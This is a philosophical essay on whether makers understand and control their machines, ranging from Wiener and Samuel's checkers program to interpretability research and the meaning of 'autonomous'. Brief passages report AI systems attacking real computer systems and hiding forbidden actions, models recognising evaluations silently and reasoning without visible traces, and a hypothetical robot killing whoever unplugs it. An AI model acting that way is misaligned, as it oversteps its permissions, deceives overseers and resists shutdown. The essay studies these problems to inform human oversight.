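Lovelace stopped at step 3. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attributed the rest, which is an assumption, to "the man in the street". People hear that a machine can produce only what they have put into it, and often conclude that they can interfere with it at any time. Wiener thought they should give up the whole attitude.

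The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines surprised him very often, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who thinks of a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A child can learn the rules of chess without learning who wins from a given position. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

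His reply shows that "ordered" is ambiguous. If it means that people ordered each result, the first premise is false of any machine that surprises its programmer. If it means that they ordered the rules, the premise may be true, but then step 3 establishes only that people knew the rules.

Step 4 would be false even if machines never surprised anyone. It infers from what determined a machine's behaviour that somebody can change that behaviour now, an inference Mackie rejected. The gunner's shell does exactly what he specified, and Goethe's broom did what the apprentice had ordered, but the gunner cannot redirect the shell once he has fired it and the apprentice could not stop the broom.

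### A game between creator and creature

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener approached the question through religion. In the Book of Job and John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. Orthodox Jews and Christians believe that the Devil is one of God's creatures, so all his abilities seem to have come from God. Only a fool would play against an omnipotent and omniscient God, but if the contest is real, God might lose it and is therefore less than omnipotent. Wiener had limited patience with paradoxes about omnipotence, a word he thought expressed reverence for very great power. He asked instead whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with its own creature.

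A game is significant if neither player already knows a policy that settles the result. Ticktacktoe is not significant, because anyone who learns the right replies can be sure of at least a draw. Wiener pointed out that chess and checkers would be equally trivial for an omniscient being, but that people still had to play them to find out who would win. Checkers has since lost some of its uncertainty, because a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

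Wiener thought that an inventor who builds a game-playing machine takes on the role of a limited creator. His example was Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program learned from experience and, for a time, regularly beat him.

### How Samuel's program learned

The program, which Samuel described in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, chose a move in three steps.

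1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. Early in the game it normally looked at least three moves ahead. It went further if captures were pending, but never beyond twenty.
2. It gave each position at the end of these sequences a score, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Each *x* measures how far one side is ahead in some respect, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move. Each *w* is a weight, which fixes how much that respect counts.
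3. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always choose the highest score available and that its opponent would always choose the lowest.

Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +20 and −7, and another allows replies leading to +4 and +3. A sensible opponent would answer the first move with the reply that leads to −7, so the program chooses the second move, which guarantees at least +3.

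Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler kind, the program stored positions with their scores and looked them up when they came up again. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played very good openings and poor middle games, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

The other kind changed the weights. He had no list of correct scores to check them against, so he relied on the fact that a score based on looking ahead is more reliable than one based on the position as it stands. At each turn, the program compared the score saved from its previous turn with a new one found by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so features that had raised the old score deserved more weight and features that had lowered it deserved less. If the new score was lower, the reverse applied. The program set the weights indirectly,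 from a running record of how well each feature agreed with these errors.

The program also changed which features it used. It had 38 to choose from, apart from the count of pieces, and used 16 at a time. When one feature had repeatedly shown the weakest connection with the errors, the program moved it to the end of a reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the front.

The program practiced by playing itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to keep it from getting stuck. Learning was erratic in the first series of 28 games, and some fairly good amateurs who tried the program partway through found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made several changes, including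 replacing features more slowly and requiring Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights. In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough for a computer to learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours in his 1960 article and as "a day or so" in his book. He wrote in the article that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them.

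The program's superiority was modest. Wiener mentions in the book that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program became famous in 1962 by winning one game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, who blundered badly and gave away a king. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

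### What losing at checkers shows

While the program was winning, Samuel lacked control only in that he could not find moves that would save him from defeat. But he was limited to legal moves only because he had agreed to play checkers. As the program's maker, he could have switched off the computer or reduced how far the program looked ahead. He also mentions that he could restore an earlier state of the program by hand if the learning went wrong.

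Samuel also controlled the program's goal. The program could change the weights of its other features, but not the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, because he had fixed that rule as part of its task. If he had reversed the rule, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would have made it better at that. He was also trying to build a program that could beat him, so losing to it would not have meant that he had lost control of its training.

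Samuel's defeat by his own checkers program is weak evidence that he had lost control of it, but much stronger evidence that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have beaten it easily. This is slightly too strong, since foreseeing every move of a perfect checkers player would bring only a draw. But the program was far from perfect, so Wiener's conclusion that Samuel had not foreseen all its habits stands.

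Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought that Wiener had become almost paranoid about automation in later life.

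Samuel convincingly explains where his program got its aims, and so what determined its behaviour. But he could control the program afterwards because he could switch it off and change its weights. Another program might get its aims just as completely from its programmer and run somewhere the programmer could do neither.

Losing a game does amount to losing control when the loser cannot stop playing, or when the stakes include the means of stopping. Checkers meets neither condition, but Wiener was also thinking of war. His 1960 article predicts that learning machines may one day help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, since enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country in the process. Nobody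 could then call off the game and adjust the weights. (Wiener's further worry, that machines may act faster than people can understand them, concerns knowledge more than skill.)

Wiener also compared machines with slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is clever enough to be useful and completely obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both. He suspected that many enslaved Greek philosophers had really controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. A master who lost to such a slave at board games could still have sold him, but would have had more reason to worry if he had also let the slave handle his money, write his letters and tell him whom to trust.

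## Whether makers understand what they make

A maker who can switch off a machine still has to know when to do it. Many philosophers have assumed that making the machine is enough to give someone this knowledge. Their principle, known as maker's knowledge, is that whoever makes something understands it best.

### Aristotle, Hobbes and Vico

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle compared craft with mere experience. As Winner recounts, he thought that people with experience know that something works, while experts also know why. In Aristotle's example, an experienced healer remembers that a remedy helped Callias and then Socrates, whereas a physician knows what kind of patient it helps and why. Aristotle ranked master craftsmen above their workmen because the masters could explain what they were doing.

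Thomas Hobbes applied to politics the principle that makers understand what they make. His *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an artificial man that people create. A few years later, he argued that people can have certain knowledge of geometry because they draw the figures themselves, and of politics because they make the commonwealth themselves. They did not make natural bodies, so they have to use the effects to infer how those bodies are constructed.

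Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, gave the principle its best-known formula in 1710, when he wrote that the true is the made. He argued that God fully knows nature because God made it, and that people fully know mathematics because they made up its elements, but know nature only from the outside. In his later *New Science*, Vico added that people can understand history because they made the world of nations.

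Under Vico's version, engineers understand less of what they build than it first seems. They made neither the steel nor the steam in a boiler, so by his standard they understand the boiler only in part. Vico also didn't think people had foreseen the societies they made. He believed marriage, for example, had grown out of aims quite different from the ones it came to serve. Even mathematicians, who can define a prime number in one line, are still discovering what follows from the definition.

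### From making to controlling

People who expect makers to control their machines often seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. Whoever makes a thing knows what its parts are and why they are there.
2. Whoever knows this also knows how the thing will behave.
3. Whoever knows how a thing will behave can change or stop it when necessary.
4. So makers control what they make.

The first premise does not hold for anyone who follows a recipe without knowing why it works. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anybody knew that yeast was alive. The premise also does not hold for large projects in which each engineer understands only one part.

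The second premise is false whenever the consequences of a design are too hard to work out. Turing made this point in reply to Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing. Behaviour also depends on surroundings that the maker may know nothing about. An architect, for example, can understand a footbridge perfectly and still be surprised by how a crowd walks across it.

The third premise is false for a gunner, who knows where his shell is going but cannot stop it after firing. It is also false for anyone who learns how a thing behaves only after it has caused damage.

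### Making a thing and starting a process

Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) gives an account of making that supports the whole argument and an account of action that undermines it. A carpenter works from a model, either a mental image or a drawing, which exists before the work begins and survives it. The work has a definite beginning and a predictable end, the finished table. The carpenter can also undo it, because human hands can destroy whatever they produce. For Arendt, this makes the craftsman master of himself and of what he does.

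She uses "action" to mean what people do among other people. An action may have a definite beginning, but it never has a predictable end. Everyone it affects can act in turn, so the person who began it depends on what all the others do next. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes her as writing that action takes place in a medium "where every reaction becomes a chain reaction".

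In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program he had written that copied itself from one computer to another. He had tried to limit its spread by having it check whether each computer already had a copy. If the computer reported that it did, the program usually left it alone. But administrators might set their computers to report a copy falsely, so Morris had the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to the appeal court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he underestimated how often computers would be checked. Computers across the country slowed down or crashed. A friend sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

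Arendt's contrast is too sharp, because people can predict and reverse some of what they start. Car makers recall faulty cars every year, which they can do because the cars do not copy themselves and the makers have records of who bought them. Arendt also claims that makers could survive the destruction of any object they make. This is true of tables, but the people in Forster's story could not have survived the destruction of the Machine, and a modern city could not easily do without its power grid. Arendt herself thought modern technology had gone beyond the carpenter's kind of making, since people now start natural processes that would never have happened without them.

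### Producing more than one can imagine

The philosopher Günther Anders, Arendt's former husband, thought that makers may fail to grasp a thing even when they can predict exactly what it will do. His main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), has only recently appeared in English. According to Against the Current (2026), readers used to know him mainly through his connections to Arendt, Heidegger and others, but this has largely changed.

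In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs presents the "Promethean gap" as one of Anders's key concepts. It is the gap between what people can produce with technology and what they can imagine or feel. Anders's central example was the atomic bomb. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but nobody can picture that many deaths, or mourn them as one mourns a friend. Anders thought the human capacity to feel was more or less fixed, while the capacity to produce kept growing.

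The gap can exist even with complete technical knowledge. A physicist may calculate the radius within which a bomb will kill everyone and feel nothing about the figure. Anders's objection is therefore that people who know what a thing will do may still not stop it, because the knowledge does not move them.

Institutions can partly make up for this. No one can feel the roughly forty thousand deaths on American roads each year, but officials can count them, and legislators have required seat belts based on the count. Counting helps only if someone has a reason to act on the number. *The Promethean Gap* proposes supplementing Anders's account of technology with Marx's account of capital, in which machinery tends to overwhelm living labour. If that is right, better imagination alone would not close the gap, because the machinery's owners would still have reasons to keep producing.

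### Understanding that comes too late

In 1960, Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he objected that this understanding may come too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism cannot prevent the harm. He thought human understanding had to keep pace with the machine's performance. A driver who needs ten seconds to react to a wall five seconds away has lost control of the car, even if its brakes and steering work perfectly.

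One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no other figures, so the ones that follow are invented.

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, which leaves a daily surplus of 40,000. The owner takes 30 days to notice, and the factory then takes five days to stop, running at full speed until it does. The number of unsold bottles is the daily surplus multiplied by the total delay:

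40,000 × (30 + 5) = 1,400,000

| Invented case | Daily surplus | Days to notice | Days to stop | Unsold bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original factory | 40,000 | 30 | 5 | 1,400,000 |
| Machines run twice as fast | 140,000 | 30 | 5 | 4,900,000 |
| Owner takes twice as long to notice | 40,000 | 60 | 5 | 2,600,000 |
| Factory stops instantly | 40,000 | 30 | 0 | 1,200,000 |

Doubling the speed more than triples the unsold stock, because sales stay at 60,000 and every extra bottle goes unsold. Doubling the time the owner takes to notice almost doubles the stock. A perfect off switch reduces the stock by only 200,000 bottles, because most of the delay comes before the owner knows to use it.

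Now suppose he can tolerate losing at most two million bottles. In the original factory, he has 45 days to notice the problem. If the machines run twice as fast, he has about nine, so he has to notice it almost five times as quickly.

Unsold bottles accumulate at a steady rate, but a program that copies itself can multiply faster and faster, leaving less time to correct a mistake. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes about a thousand in ten hours and about a million in twenty.

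Wiener compared the owner's condition to ataxia. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Wiener thought this could be as disabling as paralysis. The factory owner can stop production at any time, but that power is useless until he learns about the surplus. Wiener made a similar point with the sorcerer's apprentice. Even if the right spell had been somewhere in his master's library, the boy might have drowned before he found it.

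People with the power to intervene but too little information may also make things worse. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began the day with new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had old code, which started sending millions of unwanted orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to send unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

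The owner of the bottle factory can easily fix the problem by tying production to sales, so that the machines slow down when orders do and nobody needs to notice a surplus. Wiener similarly advised that people using machines they cannot interrupt in time should make quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". But following this advice requires knowing beforehand what could go wrong, and the owner had presumably thought he wanted maximum productivity.

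### Programs nobody fully understands

In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1967) explained how programmers lose their understanding of the programs they write. The old belief that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do suggests that at least the programmer understands the program. People also assume that a programmer must have a precise idea of what the program will do, because programming languages have rigid grammar. Minsky thought this assumption confused form with content, since having to write in units of fourteen lines does not make a poet more precise.

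One of his examples is a program that his colleague Warren Teitelman was developing to solve the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. The two groups have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and if the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there get eaten. The program tried moves and gave priority to those that made progress towards getting everyone across. At first, the missionaries got eaten. Teitelman then typed in "advice" telling the part of the program that measured progress to reject the dangerous arrangements.

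A programmer can give such advice without knowing how that part of the program works or where it is, so he may not know when the program will use it. Earlier advice may cause the program to skip the measurement in certain situations, so that a missionary gets eaten anyway. The programmer can then study the whole program until he understands the fault, or he can add more advice, which is quicker. Minsky wrote that after enough of these patches, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know" and watches the program as if it were an unpredictable individual.

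Minsky expected programs to become even harder to understand once several people could work on one from different terminals. Each would add advice after testing different examples, and nobody would understand the result. The program might even deteriorate until no one could repair it. He objected to the claim that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, saying that there "isn't any one programmer".

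Still, people wrote every line of the programs he described, and whoever wrote a line knew the reason for it at the time. Someone with enough patience could read all the lines and work out what they did together, but that might take years, which would be little use to anyone who needed an answer quickly.

### Grown, not built

Nobody designed most of what is inside a modern AI system. A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by giving it text and measuring how badly it predicts the next word. For each weight, a procedure calculates which direction of change would have made the prediction slightly better, then moves the weight a little that way. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the text, the general shape of the formula and the training procedure, but they do not choose the weights and could not say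 what most of them do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the process that produces the weights, but not how the weights produce the system's behaviour. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* likewise says that neural networks grow like plants, whereas people build bridges. In Aristotle's terms, the engineers have experience without craft, because they know that the model works but not why.

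Samuel's checkers program set its own weights, as a modern network does, but he had chosen every feature it weighed. If the weight on freedom of movement went up, he knew what had changed. A modern network learns its features during training, and nobody labels them.

Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares ordinary training to open-loop control, in which a machine runs without checking its results. A toaster on a timer, for example, keeps heating even if the bread is burning. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks, wants engineers to be able to steer training as it happens. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the comparison fits Wiener's worry well, because engineers who find out what a model has learned only after training ends are in the position of the factory owner.

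### Looking inside

Engineers can at least record every weight and every intermediate result in a network. According to Hyperdimensional, this gives them a big advantage over scientists who study living organisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to turn these numbers into an explanation of how the network works.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first looked for single neurons (the units that make up a network) that each represented a single concept, such as cats. They soon found that neurons and concepts matched far less neatly. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. In a tiny model of 512 neurons, for example, one combination seemed to represent God. But when different teams mapped the same larger model, their maps differed. A combination that supposedly represented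 "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection.

Some of the explanations may not have explained anything. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons they were making. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. A plausible explanation therefore does not show that a maker understands a network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

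In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most people in the field had thought. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns against treating the two percentages as measures of the same thing.

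Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also worries about how neurons combine. He suggests that a neuron that detects pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows how someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know what the whole network will do, just as Minsky's programmer could not say how the parts of his program would interact.

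Two leading teams have meanwhile stopped making complete understanding their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His team had long tried to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but it now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. This is partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company urgently wants to know why.

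### Controlling what one only partly understands

One reply is that people have never needed complete understanding to control things. Drivers who cannot explain how a gearbox works still get to work safely. Farmers grew reliable wheat crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, so even something "grown" can be predictable. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, although researchers still dispute how it works. They test their patients' blood because a dose slightly too high is poisonous. Hyperdimensional gives the example of steam engines, which people built and used long before they had a science of thermodynamics.

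These cases show that maker's knowledge is not necessary for control. A doctor who prescribes lithium needs to know what to measure, what level is dangerous and what to do when a patient reaches it. She can learn all that from other patients. But she must have a warning early enough to act on, which the owner of the bottle factory lacked.

But people often acquired this practical knowledge through accidents. Steam engines had safety valves from early on, but boilers still exploded regularly in the nineteenth century. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. Engineers could keep learning because each explosion destroyed only one boat, and they could improve the others. Partial understanding is a poor basis for control when a single failure would be too large to recover from.

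Testing also works best on things that behave the same way in tests as they do in use. An inspector can put a boiler under high pressure and trust the result, because a boiler cannot detect an inspection. AI systems can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a new tool that was used to examine the model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One part of the tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and a second part tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The researchers train the two parts together, so that the text has to carry enough information for the reconstruction to succeed. In some tests, the text indicated that Claude believed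 it was being evaluated, although it had not said so.

The training does not directly reward the tool for giving a true description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even without giving anyone a full understanding of the network, a tool like this could improve control by warning engineers while there is still time to intervene. Engineers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

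## What "autonomous" means when it is said of a machine

People often call an AI system autonomous if it can work for hours without anyone directing each step. Immanuel Kant applied the same word to the will, and thought that only rational beings could be autonomous. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, asks how a term for something essentially human came to describe vehicles. The word now has at least three senses, and a machine can be autonomous in one sense but not the others.

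### Three senses of the word

In ancient Greece, an autonomous city was one that made its own laws. Kant applied the idea to the will and contrasted it with heteronomy, in which something other than the will's own law determines what a person does. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper never overcharges. He is not acting autonomously if he is honest only because cheats lose customers. He must be honest because he thinks everyone ought to be, which is a law he has given himself. Autonomy in Kant's sense is not the freedom to do whatever one likes. Many philosophers now use the word more loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) describes an autonomous agent as one that decides by itself what its goal or principle will be, as when someone decides to devote her life to knowledge or justice.

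Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, a machine's capacity to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) adds that the machine must choose its course of action while it is running. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. A program that buys shares in the best available company must use the data it receives to work out which company that is. If two companies tie, the program could ask its user or pick one at random, and the version that picks at random is more autonomous. Similarly, a garden sprinkler that measures soil moisture has more operational autonomy than one on a timer, whose owner must switch it off after heavy rain.

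The third sense is independence from human direction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. But people can have authority without power, as when a railway company has every right to stop its runaway train but no means of doing so. Losing control is a matter of power, so a thing is independent in the relevant sense if no person directs it or is able to. Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous also concerns independence, since, as Winner remarks, the outside law that technology escapes would be the human will.

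### Five cases

A thermostat has a little operational autonomy because it turns the heating on and off in response to the temperature, but anyone in the house can turn the dial. A runaway train is independent because nobody can stop it, but it isn't carrying out a task and would go down the same track whatever lay ahead.

A self-driving car sets its lane and speed, but the passenger chooses the destination, and the manufacturer can recall or reprogram the car. A chess program can find moves that its programmer would never have thought of, but it cannot decide to value beautiful play over winning.

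A joiner's apprentice in his first month can hardly cut a straight joint without supervision, so he has less operational autonomy than the car. Suppose his master tells him to fill a cracked beam and paint over it before the customer arrives, and he refuses because he thinks nobody should hide a danger from the people who will live under it. His refusal is a clear case of Kantian autonomy. If he had refused because he wanted his lunch, he would have been just as disobedient, but Kant would have called the refusal heteronomy.

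| Case | Operational autonomy | Independence from human direction | Kantian autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A little | No | No |
| Runaway train | None | Yes, until it runs out of track or speed | No |
| Self-driving car | A lot, on the road | No, as long as the passenger or the manufacturer can intervene | No |
| Chess program | A lot, at the board | No | No |
| Disobedient apprentice | Very little | In part: his master can dismiss him but cannot make him willing | Yes, if he refuses on principle |

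*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts operational and Kantian autonomy on one spectrum, which runs from choosing the means to a given goal up to generating and revising goals. The apprentice fits this scheme poorly, because he is near the bottom at carrying out tasks and near the top at choosing principles. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy as developing one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. These two conditions can occur separately, since the apprentice has his own objectives but also has an overseer, and the train has neither objectives of its own nor an overseer.

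### From driving itself to choosing its own ends

Popular arguments often begin with operational autonomy and end with something close to Kant's. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is an agent and not just another tool, because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to "cut salad or to commit murder". Spelled out, the argument would be:

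1. AI systems make decisions without human help.
2. Whatever makes decisions without human help chooses its own purposes.
3. So AI systems choose their own purposes.

Samuel's checkers program is a counterexample to step 2. It learned, changed and picked its own moves, but it could not choose whether to play checkers or what counted as winning. A knife with a camera and a motor could still kill someone without wanting to, for instance by mistaking a hand for a vegetable. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" of weapons therefore do not have to claim that weapons have wills.

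Johnson and Verdicchio think this confusion explains much of the public's fear. People hear that a machine has autonomy, imagine something with free will and interests of its own, and infer that no programming could control it. Some engineers avoid the word for this reason. J3016, a standard that defines terms for driving automation, has treated "autonomous" as a deprecated term from the start, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), because it suggests that a car governs itself. (The magazine has the word in its own title.)

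Johnson and Verdicchio also accuse some researchers of getting carried away by the metaphor. Steve Omohundro, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagined a chess robot that kills the person trying to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that a robot could do this only if somebody had given it limbs able to kill and instructions for using them. But Omohundro's robot is still pursuing its original purpose, and it needs only operational autonomy to work out that it cannot win at chess while unplugged. The reply about limbs works well against a machine that can only move chess pieces, but is much weaker against software that can run commands on a networked computer, such as the AI systems that, according to Lindsey, have attacked real computer systems.

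A machine with Kantian autonomy might not be the kind people fear. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons explain it, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. Someone who lies for convenience has to accept convenience as a reason for everyone to lie. But if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. The liar's reasons are therefore incoherent, so the lie is not an autonomous action. They argue that ethical principles are the conditions reasons must meet to be coherent, and that a truly autonomous machine would therefore have to be ethical.

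The argument is less comforting than it sounds. By the same reasoning, human swindlers don't act autonomously, yet they still take people's money. A machine that failed Hooker and Kim's test would be just as dangerous, even though we wouldn't call it autonomous. Even a machine that passed would sometimes disobey, as the apprentice did.

### Whether to say "automated" instead

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, prefers not to call machines autonomous. He traces the technical usage to factory automation. On an assembly line, engineers fix both the goal and every means of reaching it. "Autonomous" meant only a step towards flexibility in the means. He thinks "autonomous driving" should be called "automated driving", and other "autonomous" systems should be renamed in the same way, because people have to set their goals and rules from outside.

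Samuel had said much the same to Wiener in 1960, insisting that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he adds that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

But human goals have outside causes too. Adewumi and colleagues point out that genes and surroundings influence people's goals. The apprentice presumably learned honesty from his parents, who meant him to learn it. If an outside cause were enough to rule out autonomy, he would not be autonomous either.

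It seems more promising to ask what an agent can do with a goal once it has one. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, borrows a point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that controlling something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer cannot control the wind, but a good one can allow for it and score anyway. Wheeler then takes three marks of autonomy from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science:

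- The agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour.
- Those mechanisms have emerged from interactions within the agent, without a designer imposing them.
- The agent can reflect on them and change them.

Each is a matter of degree, and a machine could in principle have all three. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to form a plan for its own life and revise it in light of evidence. None of this requires the agent's goals to be uncaused. Hooker and Kim similarly hold that an action can have a complete physical cause as long as it can also be explained by reasons. For example, a hiccup has only physical causes, but someone who holds her breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason, whatever her neurons are doing.

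By this test, Rehak is right about thermostats and self-driving cars, though the origin of their goals is not what matters. As Totschnig says, a self-driving car can learn only about road traffic, so it cannot consider whether a trip to the airport is worth making. Language models are harder to classify. Rehak attributes the variation in their answers to randomness that developers deliberately built in. That may be so, but the developers did not choose the weights, so they did not set a model's aims the way a passenger sets a destination. This does not give the model Kantian autonomy, but it does complicate the claim that people set its goals.

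Calling a self-driving car "automated" would discourage people from imagining that it has a will. But the word applies equally to a conveyor belt, and it leaves out how much the car does without a driver, which buyers and regulators need to know. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint that engineers blur autonomy and automatism, but finds no absolute boundary between them.

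### Wiener's argument from slavery

Aristotle described slaves as living instruments. Winner quotes his remark that masters would need no slaves if every tool could do its own work, as if a shuttle could weave by itself. Wiener thought that tools of this kind would give their owners a slaveholder's problem. Slavery is bad because it is cruel, he wrote in 1960, but it is also self-contradictory. One can set out his argument like this:

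1. People want a machine, like a slave, to be intelligent enough to help with their tasks.
2. They also want it to be completely subservient.
3. Complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.
4. So people want something from the machine that they cannot have, and the more intelligent it becomes, the closer it comes to dominating them.

Wiener supports step 3 only with his suspicion about Greek slaves and their Roman masters. In a 1949 passage that Vice quotes, he had written that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of "possible defiance". That is a weaker claim, because a machine that could defy its owner may never do so.

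The best objection to step 3 is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including obedience. A Greek slave is poor evidence against this, because he presumably had a life and wishes of his own before anyone bought him, whereas an engineer would not have to give a machine any wish to be free. A machine that wanted to obey would also have a reason to keep that goal, since losing it would make the machine obey less, which would be a bad result by its present standard.

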